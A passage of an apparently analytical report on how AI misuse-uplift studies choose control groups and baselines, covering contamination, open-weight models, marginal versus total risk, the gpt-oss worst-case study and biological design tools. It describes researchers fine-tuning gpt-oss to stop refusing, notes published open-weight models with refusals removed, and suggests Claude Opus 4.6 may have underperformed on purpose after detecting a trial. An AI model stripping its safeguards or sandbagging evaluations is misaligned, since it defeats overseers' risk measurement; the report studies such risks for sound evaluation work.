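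Anthropic's red teaming also relies on expert judgement instead of a control group. Experts rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means the model gave them nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. They have to imagine what searching would have produced, and their ratings can differ widely. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

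That system card doesn't describe any human group that worked without a model. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. It did run a planning exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

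All five teams had the model, so the exercise compares levels of expertise but cannot show how the generalists would have done without the model. When Anthropic asked, seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without it.

The newest figures are also estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model. At eight hours a day, that is seven and a half times the 16 hours participants had. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

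These numbers are easy to collect and may be roughly right, but "without Mythos 5.2" does not specify which other tools a person could use. One grader might imagine a person with a search engine and another a person with Claude Opus 5.5, who would surely need less time. Participants had also just spent two working days relying on the model, so they were not well placed to guess how they would have managed without it. Mowshowitz thinks this model is unlikely to have crossed a dangerous threshold, but is not convinced that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

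### Amazon's study of four domains

Gupta and colleagues kept a large control group. They invited more than 7,000 people to take part, vetted over 2,000 who registered, and collected usable plans from 527 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. (The group sizes in their results add up to 531.) In all but the nuclear domain, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The researchers wanted people who could act on a model's guidance but still needed it.

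Each participant received a scenario with a fictional attacker and wrote a plan in a structured form. The researchers divided people in each domain into three groups:

- The crossover group planned for six hours without the model and returned for a four-hour second day to revise their plans with it.
- The control-only group planned for one day without the model.
- The treatment-only group planned for one day with it.

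To estimate generative uplift, the researchers compared the treatment-only group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model (49 plans against 90 in biology). For revisionist uplift, they compared the crossover group's plans before and after the second day.

A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model, and each plan received four to six sets of ratings. Technical experts judged whether each stage was accurate, complete and likely to work. Operational experts, from terrorism research, the military, intelligence or law enforcement, judged whether the attacker would be caught. Facilitators helped to keep the graders blind to the model's involvement by removing remarks that revealed its use. Some graders may still have recognised its style, since OpenAI had noticed that answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and more detailed.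 The ratings are also predictions, because nobody could test whether a plan would succeed.

Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift in advance. The difference on a measure had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the measure's range, or ten percentage points for a probability. At least one measure had to meet both conditions in both the generative and revisionist comparisons.

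Because the comparison between separate groups also had to show uplift, the benefit of an extra day's work, which may inflate the revisionist estimate, could not produce a finding of material uplift by itself. But the rule would miss a model that helped people greatly with new plans and not at all with old ones. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist comparisons did show significant changes in opposite directions. OpenAI had argued after its own study that missing a real risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm. By that standard, the Amazon rule makes the wrong trade-off, because it reduces false alarms by making real risks easier to miss.

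Only the radiological domain met the rule, and the gains there were clearest among people who used the model to create plans. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the technical side. The researchers found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domains.

The chemical and radiological results show the value of the control group most clearly. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, so judged by its output alone, the model looked equally worrying in both. But the radiological domain was the only one where people with the model wrote materially better plans than people with a search engine.

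Before release, Amazon responded to the radiological finding by adding targeted training data and updating its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test.

The study's weak point is that its definition covers all publicly available tools, but its control group had only a search engine and no open-weight model. Gupta and colleagues' own comparison of company policies lists Meta's baseline as textbooks, the internet and existing AI, so at least one other developer counts existing models among the resources people already have.

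The mismatch matters most for the radiological result. If an open-weight model could have given the controls much of the same help, the uplift over publicly available tools would be smaller than the study suggests, or absent. The other three results would probably hold with a stronger control group, unless the tested model made the extra tools more useful.

It is also unclear whether the groups with the model could search the web. Gupta and colleagues write that the group without the model "instead" had internet access. If the groups with the model had no search engine, the study tested the model as a replacement for search rather than an addition to it, which could have hidden some of the model's effect.

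### Why "internet only" is no longer a stable condition

In early 2023, telling a control group to use the internet but no chatbot was a fairly clear instruction. Search companies have since put AI into their results. In its GPT-4 study, OpenAI warned controls that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including Google's AI search feature. Scale AI and SecureBio told their controls to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results.

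Telling people to avoid an AI search summary is less reliable than telling them not to open a chatbot, because the summary may appear above the results unprompted and participants cannot forget it once they have read it. If researchers allow the summaries, the control group has an AI model whose quality depends on the search company. Removing them gives a cleaner comparison, but with a kind of search that fewer people now use. Gupta and colleagues call their controls' search engine "traditional", which suggests it had no AI features, but they do not say how they arranged this. Anthropic's description of the Mythos Preview trial does not explain what "internet-only" excluded.

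Whatever the researchers choose, the search engine can change during a study or between studies. Suppose a developer runs the same trial two years in a row and finds 30 points of uplift the first year and 20 the second. The newer model may be less helpful, or the control group may have had better AI summaries in its search results. Both reports would describe the control condition in the same words, so readers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

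Web pages written with AI raise a similar problem, and researchers have even less control over it. If someone asks a chatbot a technical question and posts the answer on a forum, a control participant can find that answer without breaking any rule, even when chatbots are blocked. This could lower measured uplift if the pages help controls, or raise it if errors in the pages mislead them. OpenAI tracked its participants' web searches, and such records would be a starting point for checking, but nobody has a dependable way to tell which pages came from a model, and the size of the effect is unknown.

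The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguish contamination, where people in the control group use forbidden AI themselves, from spillover, where they get its help indirectly, for instance by talking to someone in the treatment group. One interviewee expects cheating to be a much bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials. A patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug probably can't get it, whereas a participant with internet access can open a chatbot in seconds.

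The effect on the result is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let c be the share of the control group that secretly uses an outside model N, and suppose that these people benefit from it as much as anyone else would. The measured uplift is then

$$U_{\text{measured}} = U(M \mid B) - c\,U(N \mid B)$$

In the earlier invented example, the tested model adds 30 points over web search alone and the outside model adds 25. If a fifth of the controls cheat by using the outside model, the measured uplift falls from 30 points to 25, and if two fifths cheat, it falls to 20. Contamination therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is, and the error grows as outside models improve.

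### Blocking, monitoring and amnesty

To prevent contamination, some of the practitioners suggested blocking AI websites, either by lending participants restricted laptops or by blocking the sites across a network. This stops casual use on the study's equipment, but anyone with a phone can get round it. Researchers also have to keep the list of blocked sites up to date, and a list of chatbot addresses will not block AI features inside sites that participants are allowed to use. Blocking whole search engines would block more of these features but would leave the control group with a set of tools that no real person has.

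Monitoring can cover some of these gaps. OpenAI brought its experts to a secure site, took their phones and had a proctor watch their screens. This is about as strict as a human study can be, and it was practical because sessions lasted no more than five hours. OpenAI mentions taking phones and checking screens in person only for the experts, but the students probably needed watching more because they had a stronger habit of using AI.

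Few people would accept such supervision for weeks. Paskov and colleagues write that a long study in a natural setting is closer to real use but gives people more chances to cheat and to share what they have learned. Researchers can reduce sharing by scheduling the two groups at different times or by recruiting participants who are unlikely to know each other, but neither measure stops someone from using a chatbot alone at home.

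Some practitioners also recommend an amnesty period after the study, when researchers invite participants to admit breaking the rules, promise not to penalise them, and exclude the data of those who do. An amnesty can uncover cheating that no device recorded, but participants may still keep quiet because they are embarrassed or do not believe the promise. Someone who glanced at an AI summary may not think of it as cheating.

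Removing controls who confess to cheating, or whom monitoring catches, can also undo the balance that random assignment created, because it drops people from only one group. Suppose that 20 of 100 controls would succeed with search alone, that 50 of 100 people succeed with the model, and that 20 controls cheat. The true uplift is 30 percentage points. If the cheats were all people who had got stuck and would have failed, removing them leaves 20 successes among 80 people, or 25%, and the uplift appears to be 25 points. If they were skilled people, half of whom would have succeeded anyway, removing them leaves 10 successes among 80, or 12.5%, and the uplift appears to be 37.5 points.

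Excluding controls who admit to using a chatbot can raise or lower the estimate, and researchers will rarely know which. It seems safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate how common cheating was. A footnote is enough if 2% of controls admit to it, but if 30% do, the researchers no longer have an internet-only control group and should say so.

Several practitioners would rather give participants less reason to cheat. A bonus for success is the obvious incentive in a misuse study, because real attackers badly want to succeed, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also rewards control participants for cheating. Without a bonus, participants are less tempted to cheat but may not try very hard, and a control group that doesn't try will make the model look more helpful than it is. Researchers could pay the bonus only to people who follow the rules, but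 that works only if they can detect violations.

### How practitioners choose controls and what they would standardise

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed the 16 who agreed, in July and August 2025. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six concerned biology and seven dealt in some way with misuse. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons, so the interviews include some experience that would otherwise have stayed private. Because only one interviewee worked for an AI company, the interviews are a better guide to practice at universities and research institutes than inside AI developers.

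The practitioners interviewed described more variety than the table shows. Some studies limit controls to basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others let them consult human experts or use alternative software. The interviewees think the right choice depends on the research question and the risk threshold in use, and they suggest asking stakeholders or looking for scientific consensus when the answer isn't obvious.

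They do want researchers to describe their choice more carefully. One proposal is to state which technology or way of working the model would replace. Another is for the field to agree on standard bundles of tools for common settings, such as academic research, so that two studies using "the standard control" would give people the same tools. Interviewees also saw a shared standard as a way for researchers to pool what they learn about contamination.

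A standard bundle would have helped with several of the studies above, for example by settling whether Amazon's search engine and Anthropic's "internet-only" condition were the same. But ordinary web search changes whenever search companies change their products, so a bundle that includes it would need a date and a rule about AI summaries. Updating the bundle could also lead to what one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem, in which each comparison uses a slightly better reference point and people fail to notice how far abilities have risen overall.

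Much of the effort to police control groups is needed only because they are barred from using any AI. A developer testing an unreleased model could let the control group use any public model, since its members can't get the one being tested. Using a chatbot would no longer break the rules, and the group's tools would be closer to what people actually have. The trial would measure how much the new model adds to existing ones, so the developer would have to record which models the control group used, because the result would depend on them.

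## Which toolkit should define the baseline as open-weight models improve

If control groups may use public AI models, researchers have to choose which ones, and they will soon have to choose again because open-weight models keep improving. Nobody can take these models back once people have downloaded them. A trial that found 30 points of uplift over web search last year might find only 10 over this year's downloadable models, even though the tested model hasn't changed. Which figure should count depends on the decision it will inform.

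### Five possible baselines

| Baseline | What people have without the tested model | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | Today's web, software and reference works, but no modern AI | Judging how much danger AI has added altogether |
| A fixed past date | The tools that existed then | Setting a threshold that means the same thing every year |
| The best open-weight models today | Ordinary tools plus models that anyone can download | Deciding whether to release another model's weights |
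| Everything now available | All of that, plus other companies' products with their safeguards | Deciding whether to release any model now |
| The developer's previous model | Ordinary tools plus the model that the new one replaces | Deciding whether the old safeguards will do for the new model |

A baseline without AI can give different results from a baseline fixed at a past date. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI and then estimates what AI adds. Those attackers can use everything else that exists now. OpenAI's 2021 baseline also excludes software and web pages that have appeared since, even those that don't involve AI.

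The baseline's date also matters. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023-level technology as an example of a baseline without modern AI, but ChatGPT was already public by then. OpenAI has used more than one baseline date in the same document. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's April 2025 rules, quotes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold compares OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline.

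*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could calculate uplift against a baseline of "everything now available". The developer estimates how long novices would take to cause a given harm without its assistant, and how many would be willing to spend that long. It then repeats the estimate with the assistant and its safeguards in place. The difference is the uplift. The first estimate includes rivals' models, so the uplift of an unchanged assistant can change whenever a rival releases something useful.

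Comparing a model with its predecessor is easiest to arrange because the developer has both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison model. If the old model's safeguards were adequate and the new model is no more capable, the same safeguards should be enough. But an outsider learns little from this comparison unless someone has also measured what the old model contributed.

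### How developers word the comparison

The Amazon, Microsoft and Meta wordings below come from the frameworks in force in October 2025, as collected in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Google's wording comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, and OpenAI's comes from its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Developer | Wording | Baseline it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Everything available, or perhaps only search |
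| Microsoft | "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models" | Everything available, with open-weight models |
| Meta | A scenario that "would not occur without this particular model" | Everything else available |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at a severe scale" | Unstated |
| OpenAI | "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | A fixed past date |

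Only Microsoft mentions open-weight models when defining the baseline. Amazon's "existing tools" might include them, but Gupta and colleagues gave internet search, open literature and community forums as examples when they spelled out the definition for their study. Google DeepMind compares its models with other public ones when deciding how tightly to secure its own models' weights, and it may relax that security if public models with weaker security are about as capable.

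OpenAI changes the baseline between the three tiers of its scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A model in the lowest tier offers little advantage over public information or search engines. The middle tier compares a model with the 2021 tools. The top tier has no baseline, and a model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, regardless of what else the expert could have used.

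Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is less specific. Gupta and colleagues cite it for the principle that evaluations should "mimic expected usage contexts". That favours giving controls an open-weight model if the expected attackers would have one, but researchers must still decide which attackers to expect.

Thresholds are often as vague about the size of the uplift as they are about the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a consensus threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that compares a model with "other baseline resources". It notes that every current threshold requires "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, which leaves the developer to judge how much is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon for not defining "material". Gupta and colleagues have since put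 numbers on the uplift, but a ten-point gain means something very different over a search engine than over the best open-weight model.

### The argument for giving controls open-weight models

A developer can decide whether to release its own model, but it can't remove the models people have already downloaded. Any help those models would have given anyway is not a consequence of the release. Capable attackers already have them, so a control group without them doesn't represent the attackers the developer is worried about and will make the new model look more dangerous than it is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to new open-weight releases. A release that only replicates what is already cheap and accessible adds minimal risk, yet most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with what is already available.

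Open-weight models are also easier to include in the baseline than other companies' closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a developer may overestimate a rival's model or miss safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. Researchers can run an open-weight model themselves and test what it does without its safeguards.

A stronger control group can increase the uplift, although people usually consider it the lenient choice because it tends to shrink the uplift. In the code experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, Claude 3 Opus failed every time on its own but raised Llama 2 70B's success rate by 39 points.

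Even so, each step of the argument needs qualifying. Only the change matters for a release decision, but thresholds often concern what a model can do in absolute terms. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*. Comparing the model with open-weight models would not have settled whether it had Critical-level abilities, although it might have affected how OpenAI should respond.

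Counting only the change also goes wrong when several models could each do the same damage. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* compares this to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mining company can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway. Meta's wording allows the same defence, because if two public models could each make an attack possible, neither is indispensable.

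*Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, argues that the marginal-risk defence wouldn't excuse much even if it worked. There are only three to ten frontier developers, so by a naive calculation each one's share of the risk is between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is unacceptable, even a tenth of it may be too.

Attackers already have access to open-weight models, but they are much less likely to have the ability to use them fully. Getting the most from such a model means training it further, which novices usually can't do. Novices also may not know which model would help them, or may find a downloadable model harder to use than a familiar commercial one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls these problems awareness and switching costs, and considers it questionable to assume that attackers can overcome either.

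On the other hand, novices don't have to adapt a model if somebody else already has. People have published many open-weight models with the refusals trained out, and companies host open-weight models as ordinary web products. A realistic control group of novices might therefore have a ready-made, compliant open-weight model in a browser, but not a specially trained one. A group representing a well-funded organisation should have more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) proposes that researchers specify the attacker before a study begins, using six attributes that include technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field and money. Researchers could then train an open-weight model for the control group within set limits on computing power, data and expertise.

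### Giving both arms everything except the tested model

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models barred participants from posting on forums and from using email or messaging apps. In online discussion of the trial, one proposal was to allow these tools. Both arms would get the internet and every other tool an attacker could realistically use, but only one would get language models. The difference in their results would still isolate the models' contribution, and participants in both arms would work more like attackers.

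As worded, the proposal withholds all language models from the control arm, so it measures what language models add as a group. By the same logic, a trial to inform a decision about one new model, M, would give both arms the other language models and vary only access to M. In the earlier notation, that trial estimates U(M | B), with B as large as the researchers can make it.

If B includes dozens of tools, many participants may never open M because their time is limited. The trial would then measure the effect of offering M alongside many other tools, which is a reasonable guide to what happens soon after release but could understate how much M helps an attacker who knows it well. If B includes communication tools, participants can also contact people in the other arm or ask an outsider to consult a chatbot. A large B also shrinks the difference between the arms, so the trial needs more participants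 to detect it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the baseline question in August 2025, when it was preparing to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the High capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The High level is fixed, while the frontier of open models moves as competitors release new ones.

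In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusals close to zero. Then they trained one version to do well at biology with a web browser and another to do well at hacking exercises.

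For biology, the researchers used the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking for comparison. They also used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse, to represent an attacker who gets around the safeguards or splits a request into harmless parts.

| Biology test | Specially trained gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
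| Finding errors in protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long written answers on biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than all | Worse |

On four outside tests from SecureBio, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss was compared only with o3 and never beat it. None of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints. Because they all scored zero, this result can't show which model is more dangerous, but it is some evidence that none of them was very capable.

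Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. That seems a fair reading, though its clear lead over other open models came on the test whose protocols were not online, where models can't score well by remembering the source. That lead probably deserves more weight than a tie on older material.

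The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers gave gpt-oss training and tools that the other open models didn't get. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, which is a safe error when deciding whether to release it. But the other models' scores would make a poor baseline for somebody else's model. They understate what a determined attacker could get from DeepSeek or Kimi, so a new model would appear to add more than it does.

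Twelve experts with PhDs answered the troubleshooting questions to provide a human comparison, but the study did not compare people working with and without gpt-oss, so it measured gaps between models' scores, not uplift. It also shows how quickly a comparison becomes outdated, since Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late to be included in the SecureBio analysis.

Both of the model card's questions had reassuring answers here, but the answers could easily have conflicted. If another company had already released an open model at the High level, gpt-oss could have reached High too without advancing the frontier. Wallace and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they warned that a series of open-weight releases could raise the frontier to High or Critical without a clear jump at any point, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

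### How far open-weight models lag

According to James Zhang's June 2026 thesis, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed frontier models by six months to a year, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* repeats the figure. The lag differs between skills. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, was state of the art at searching and browsing as an AI agent.

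If the estimate holds for the task being tested, a control group with the best open-weight models has roughly the capabilities that closed models offered six to twelve months earlier. Comparing a new closed model with open-weight models should then give a result similar to comparing it with a closed model from the previous year.

The lag also limits how long a result stays useful. Suppose a closed model is nine months ahead and a trial takes nine months from planning to publication. By publication, open-weight models may have caught up with the tested model, and its uplift over them may be close to zero. The release could still have been harmful, because it gave people the extra help nine months early, which can matter a great deal if defences are improving in the meantime.

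General lag estimates are only a rough guide to misuse, because developers may filter biological material out of training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and models can improve after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow, and tells developers to retest when they make changes, such as to the training data, the later stages of training or the model's use of tools. But other people can make such changes to an open-weight model without telling anyone, so researchers who want a current baseline have to look for the best modified versions as well as the latest official release.

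### Small increases that add up

The main objection to a moving baseline is the "boiling frog" problem that one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees raised. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at some harmful task, and a rule allows any release that adds less than 5 percentage points to the current success rate. Five models come out one after another, perhaps from five companies.

| Release | Success before | Success after | Uplift over the current baseline | Uplift over the original baseline |
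|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 14% | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 18% | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 22% | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 26% | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, and three times as many novices now succeed. If the original toolkit is B₀ and each model Mₖ joins the toolkit for the next comparison, the separate uplifts add up to the total change:

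$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} U(M_k \mid B_{k-1}) = E[Y(B_5)] - E[Y(B_0)]$$

Limiting the marginal risk of each release does not limit the total risk, because nobody has limited the number of releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that small marginal risks could add up and lead developers to release an unacceptably dangerous technology.

The least careful developer can also set the baseline for everyone else. If that developer releases a model that adds 15 points, an equally capable model released the next week may add almost nothing and pass easily.

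Comparing a new system with existing ones is not always this permissive. European transport regulators use a principle under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When a new train replaces an old one, this keeps the total risk from rising. The principle doesn't limit total risk in the same way for open-weight models, because people keep the old models when a new one is released.

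For this reason *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes open-weight from closed releases. A company can withdraw a closed model quickly, but an open-weight release is in practice permanent. Existing open-weight models belong in the baseline because of this permanence, which also makes each addition to the baseline more serious. The paper therefore rejects approving an open-weight release by comparing it only with the previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

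### Reporting two numbers

A fixed baseline prevents the slow drift, but it also counts risk that holding back the new model would not remove. When the fifth developer in the example decides whether to release its model, 26% of novices already succeed, and holding the model back would not return that figure to 10%. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes static baselines as clear and consistent, but says they could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

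The two comparisons measure different things, and a developer can report both. For the fifth release, it would report 4 points over the tools people already have and 20 points over the original toolkit. The first figure alone would hide the trend, while the second alone could lead readers to blame one company for an increase that five companies produced.

Reporting both comparisons doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Suppose the limit is 5 points on the current comparison and 15 on the fixed one. The fourth release exceeds the second limit, with 16 points, although its developer added only 4 of them. Blocking it would be hard on that developer and would prevent only a small part of the danger.

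Instead of leading to a ban, the fixed figure could help governments decide when to strengthen defences or regulate the whole industry, which no single company can do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

Some developers have moved in this direction. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic should be candid in these reports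 about the overall risk, even where its models add little to what competitors have already made possible.

### When the ratio falls and the danger rises

The choice between ratios and differences matters more when the baseline changes. In the invented figures below, each year's control group has the previous year's best model.

| Year | Control group | With the new model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
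| 1 | 2% | 10% | 5.0 | 8 points |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 32% | 1.6 | 12 points |

Each new model adds more successes than the last, even though the ratio falls every year. If 100 people attempted the task each year, the first model would add 8 successes and the third would add 12. A reader who saw only the ratios might conclude that new models were becoming safer, and a rule that flags only ratios above 2 would flag the first model but not the other two.

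Measured ratios are also too noisy to show a trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects uplift estimates for successive models, which seem to approach a factor of 2 and then drop back with Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the drop may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was in a trial and performed below its ability.

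### Re-baselining an old finding

Most published trials compared a model with the internet alone. Anyone who wants to know what the same model adds now has to adjust or re-baseline the result. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun an uplift study as they would a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new people.

When a new open-weight model joins the baseline, evaluators need to recruit a new treatment group as well as a new control group. In the earlier invented example, 20% of people succeeded with web search and 50% with search and M. Suppose open-weight model N is then released, and 45% of a new control group succeed with search and N. Subtracting that from the old 50% gives 5 points, which is the effect of using M instead of N, because the old treatment group didn't have N. If 55% would have succeeded with search and both models,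 M adds 10 points to the new baseline.

The new participants may also differ from the old ones. One interviewee said that even the same people, tested again six months later, would perform differently because they would be more used to AI. Researchers can check for this by repeating one of the old conditions alongside the new one. If search alone now gives 26% instead of 20%, something besides N has changed, and the old 50% is probably out of date as well. Rerunning both arms avoids this problem, provided the developer still offers the original version of M.

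A cheaper method is to predict success rates from benchmark scores. Suppose that 30% of novices succeeded in earlier trials with a model that scores 40% on some benchmark, and 50% succeeded with M, which scores 60%. If N scores 55%, a straight line between those two results predicts that 45% would succeed with N. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a more elaborate version, in which experts estimate how benchmark results translate into the probability of each step in an attack. A simulation then combines their estimates and carries their uncertainty through to the final figure.

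The bridge is only as reliable as the link between benchmark scores and human success. That link was weak in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, where novices often scored well below the models they were using. N may also refuse more often than M or be harder to use. Even a perfect prediction for N alone wouldn't show how well people do with both models.

When nobody can run a new trial, researchers can at least state bounds. Assume that adding N to search and M doesn't make people worse on average, and that M helps no more when people already have N than when they don't. Then

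$$E[Y(B+M)] - E[Y(B+N)] \le U(M \mid B+N) \le U(M \mid B)$$

With the figures above, M's current uplift lies between 5 and 30 points. If nobody knows how well people do with N, the lower bound drops to zero, provided M doesn't make people do worse. The upper bound fails if the two models complement each other, as Opus and Llama 2 70B did, so anyone using it should have some reason to think that M and N give similar help.

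A range of 5 to 30 points is less precise than the original figure of 30, but it may be enough, depending on the limit. It would be enough to clear the model under a limit of 35 points and to raise concern under a limit of 3. A limit of 15 falls inside the range, so someone would have to run the new trial.

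## Whether to include biological design tools and other specialised software

People can download AI models other than chatbots. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019. A trial that gives participants web search and every public chatbot may therefore leave out software that a serious attacker would want. But adding that software makes a study harder to run and possibly more dangerous.

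### Four kinds of tool

Developers train general language models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude, mostly on text and code. These models answer questions, explain documents and write programs.

Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the shape a protein folds into. Other tools propose new sequences. Most of these tools can't hold a conversation, so the user supplies a file in the right format, chooses some settings and gets back a structure, a list of sequences or a table of scores.

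Ordinary scientific software follows procedures that programmers have written out, such as comparing two sequences, drawing a molecule or running a statistical test. Lee and colleagues leave most of it out of their threat model and concentrate on tools that predict or generate, because software that only describes existing biological material doesn't remove the main obstacles to making new weapons.

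An agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it run the other kinds of tool. The user states a goal, and the agent can read the documentation, prepare the input, start the program and handle error messages. According to *BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on whole computational studies, assistants such as Biomni and Claude Science now come bundled with biomedical tools and databases. People can therefore use specialised software without knowing its name.

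### The case for including them

Until recently, many researchers treated language models and design tools as separate problems. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warned that some design tools could make deadlier attacks possible rather than lower skill barriers. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, likewise calls them a different threat surface from language models. In the usual shorthand, language models "raise the floor" by helping novices, and design tools "raise the ceiling" by helping experts. Giving novices chatbots in one study and experts design tools in another would be enough only if this division covered all the risks.

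The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that combining a language model with a biological design tool may create risks that testing either one alone would miss. To use an advanced design tool, people often have to choose the right one, work at a command line, write scripts, interpret technical output and pass results from one program to the next. A language model can help with all of these tasks without contributing any new biology. This help may therefore matter most to people who understand some biology but have no computational training.

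Many of the tools are openly available, and some are worrying in themselves. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a closer look). These ratings cover what the tools could do when skilled people use them, but not how many people could operate them or how much a language model would change that number. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a distinct lack of empirical research on the biosecurity risks of such tools.

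### How well agents operate the software

Since then, several groups have tested agents on biology software. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio benchmark that divides a protein design project into one planning task and eight steps for carrying out the plan. Seven of the 15 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused every task. Eleven human experts, who could search the web but not use AI assistants, did three of the nine tasks. The table compares the experts' average scores, out of 1, with those of the two best models.

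| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Operating a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Interpreting another tool's output | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

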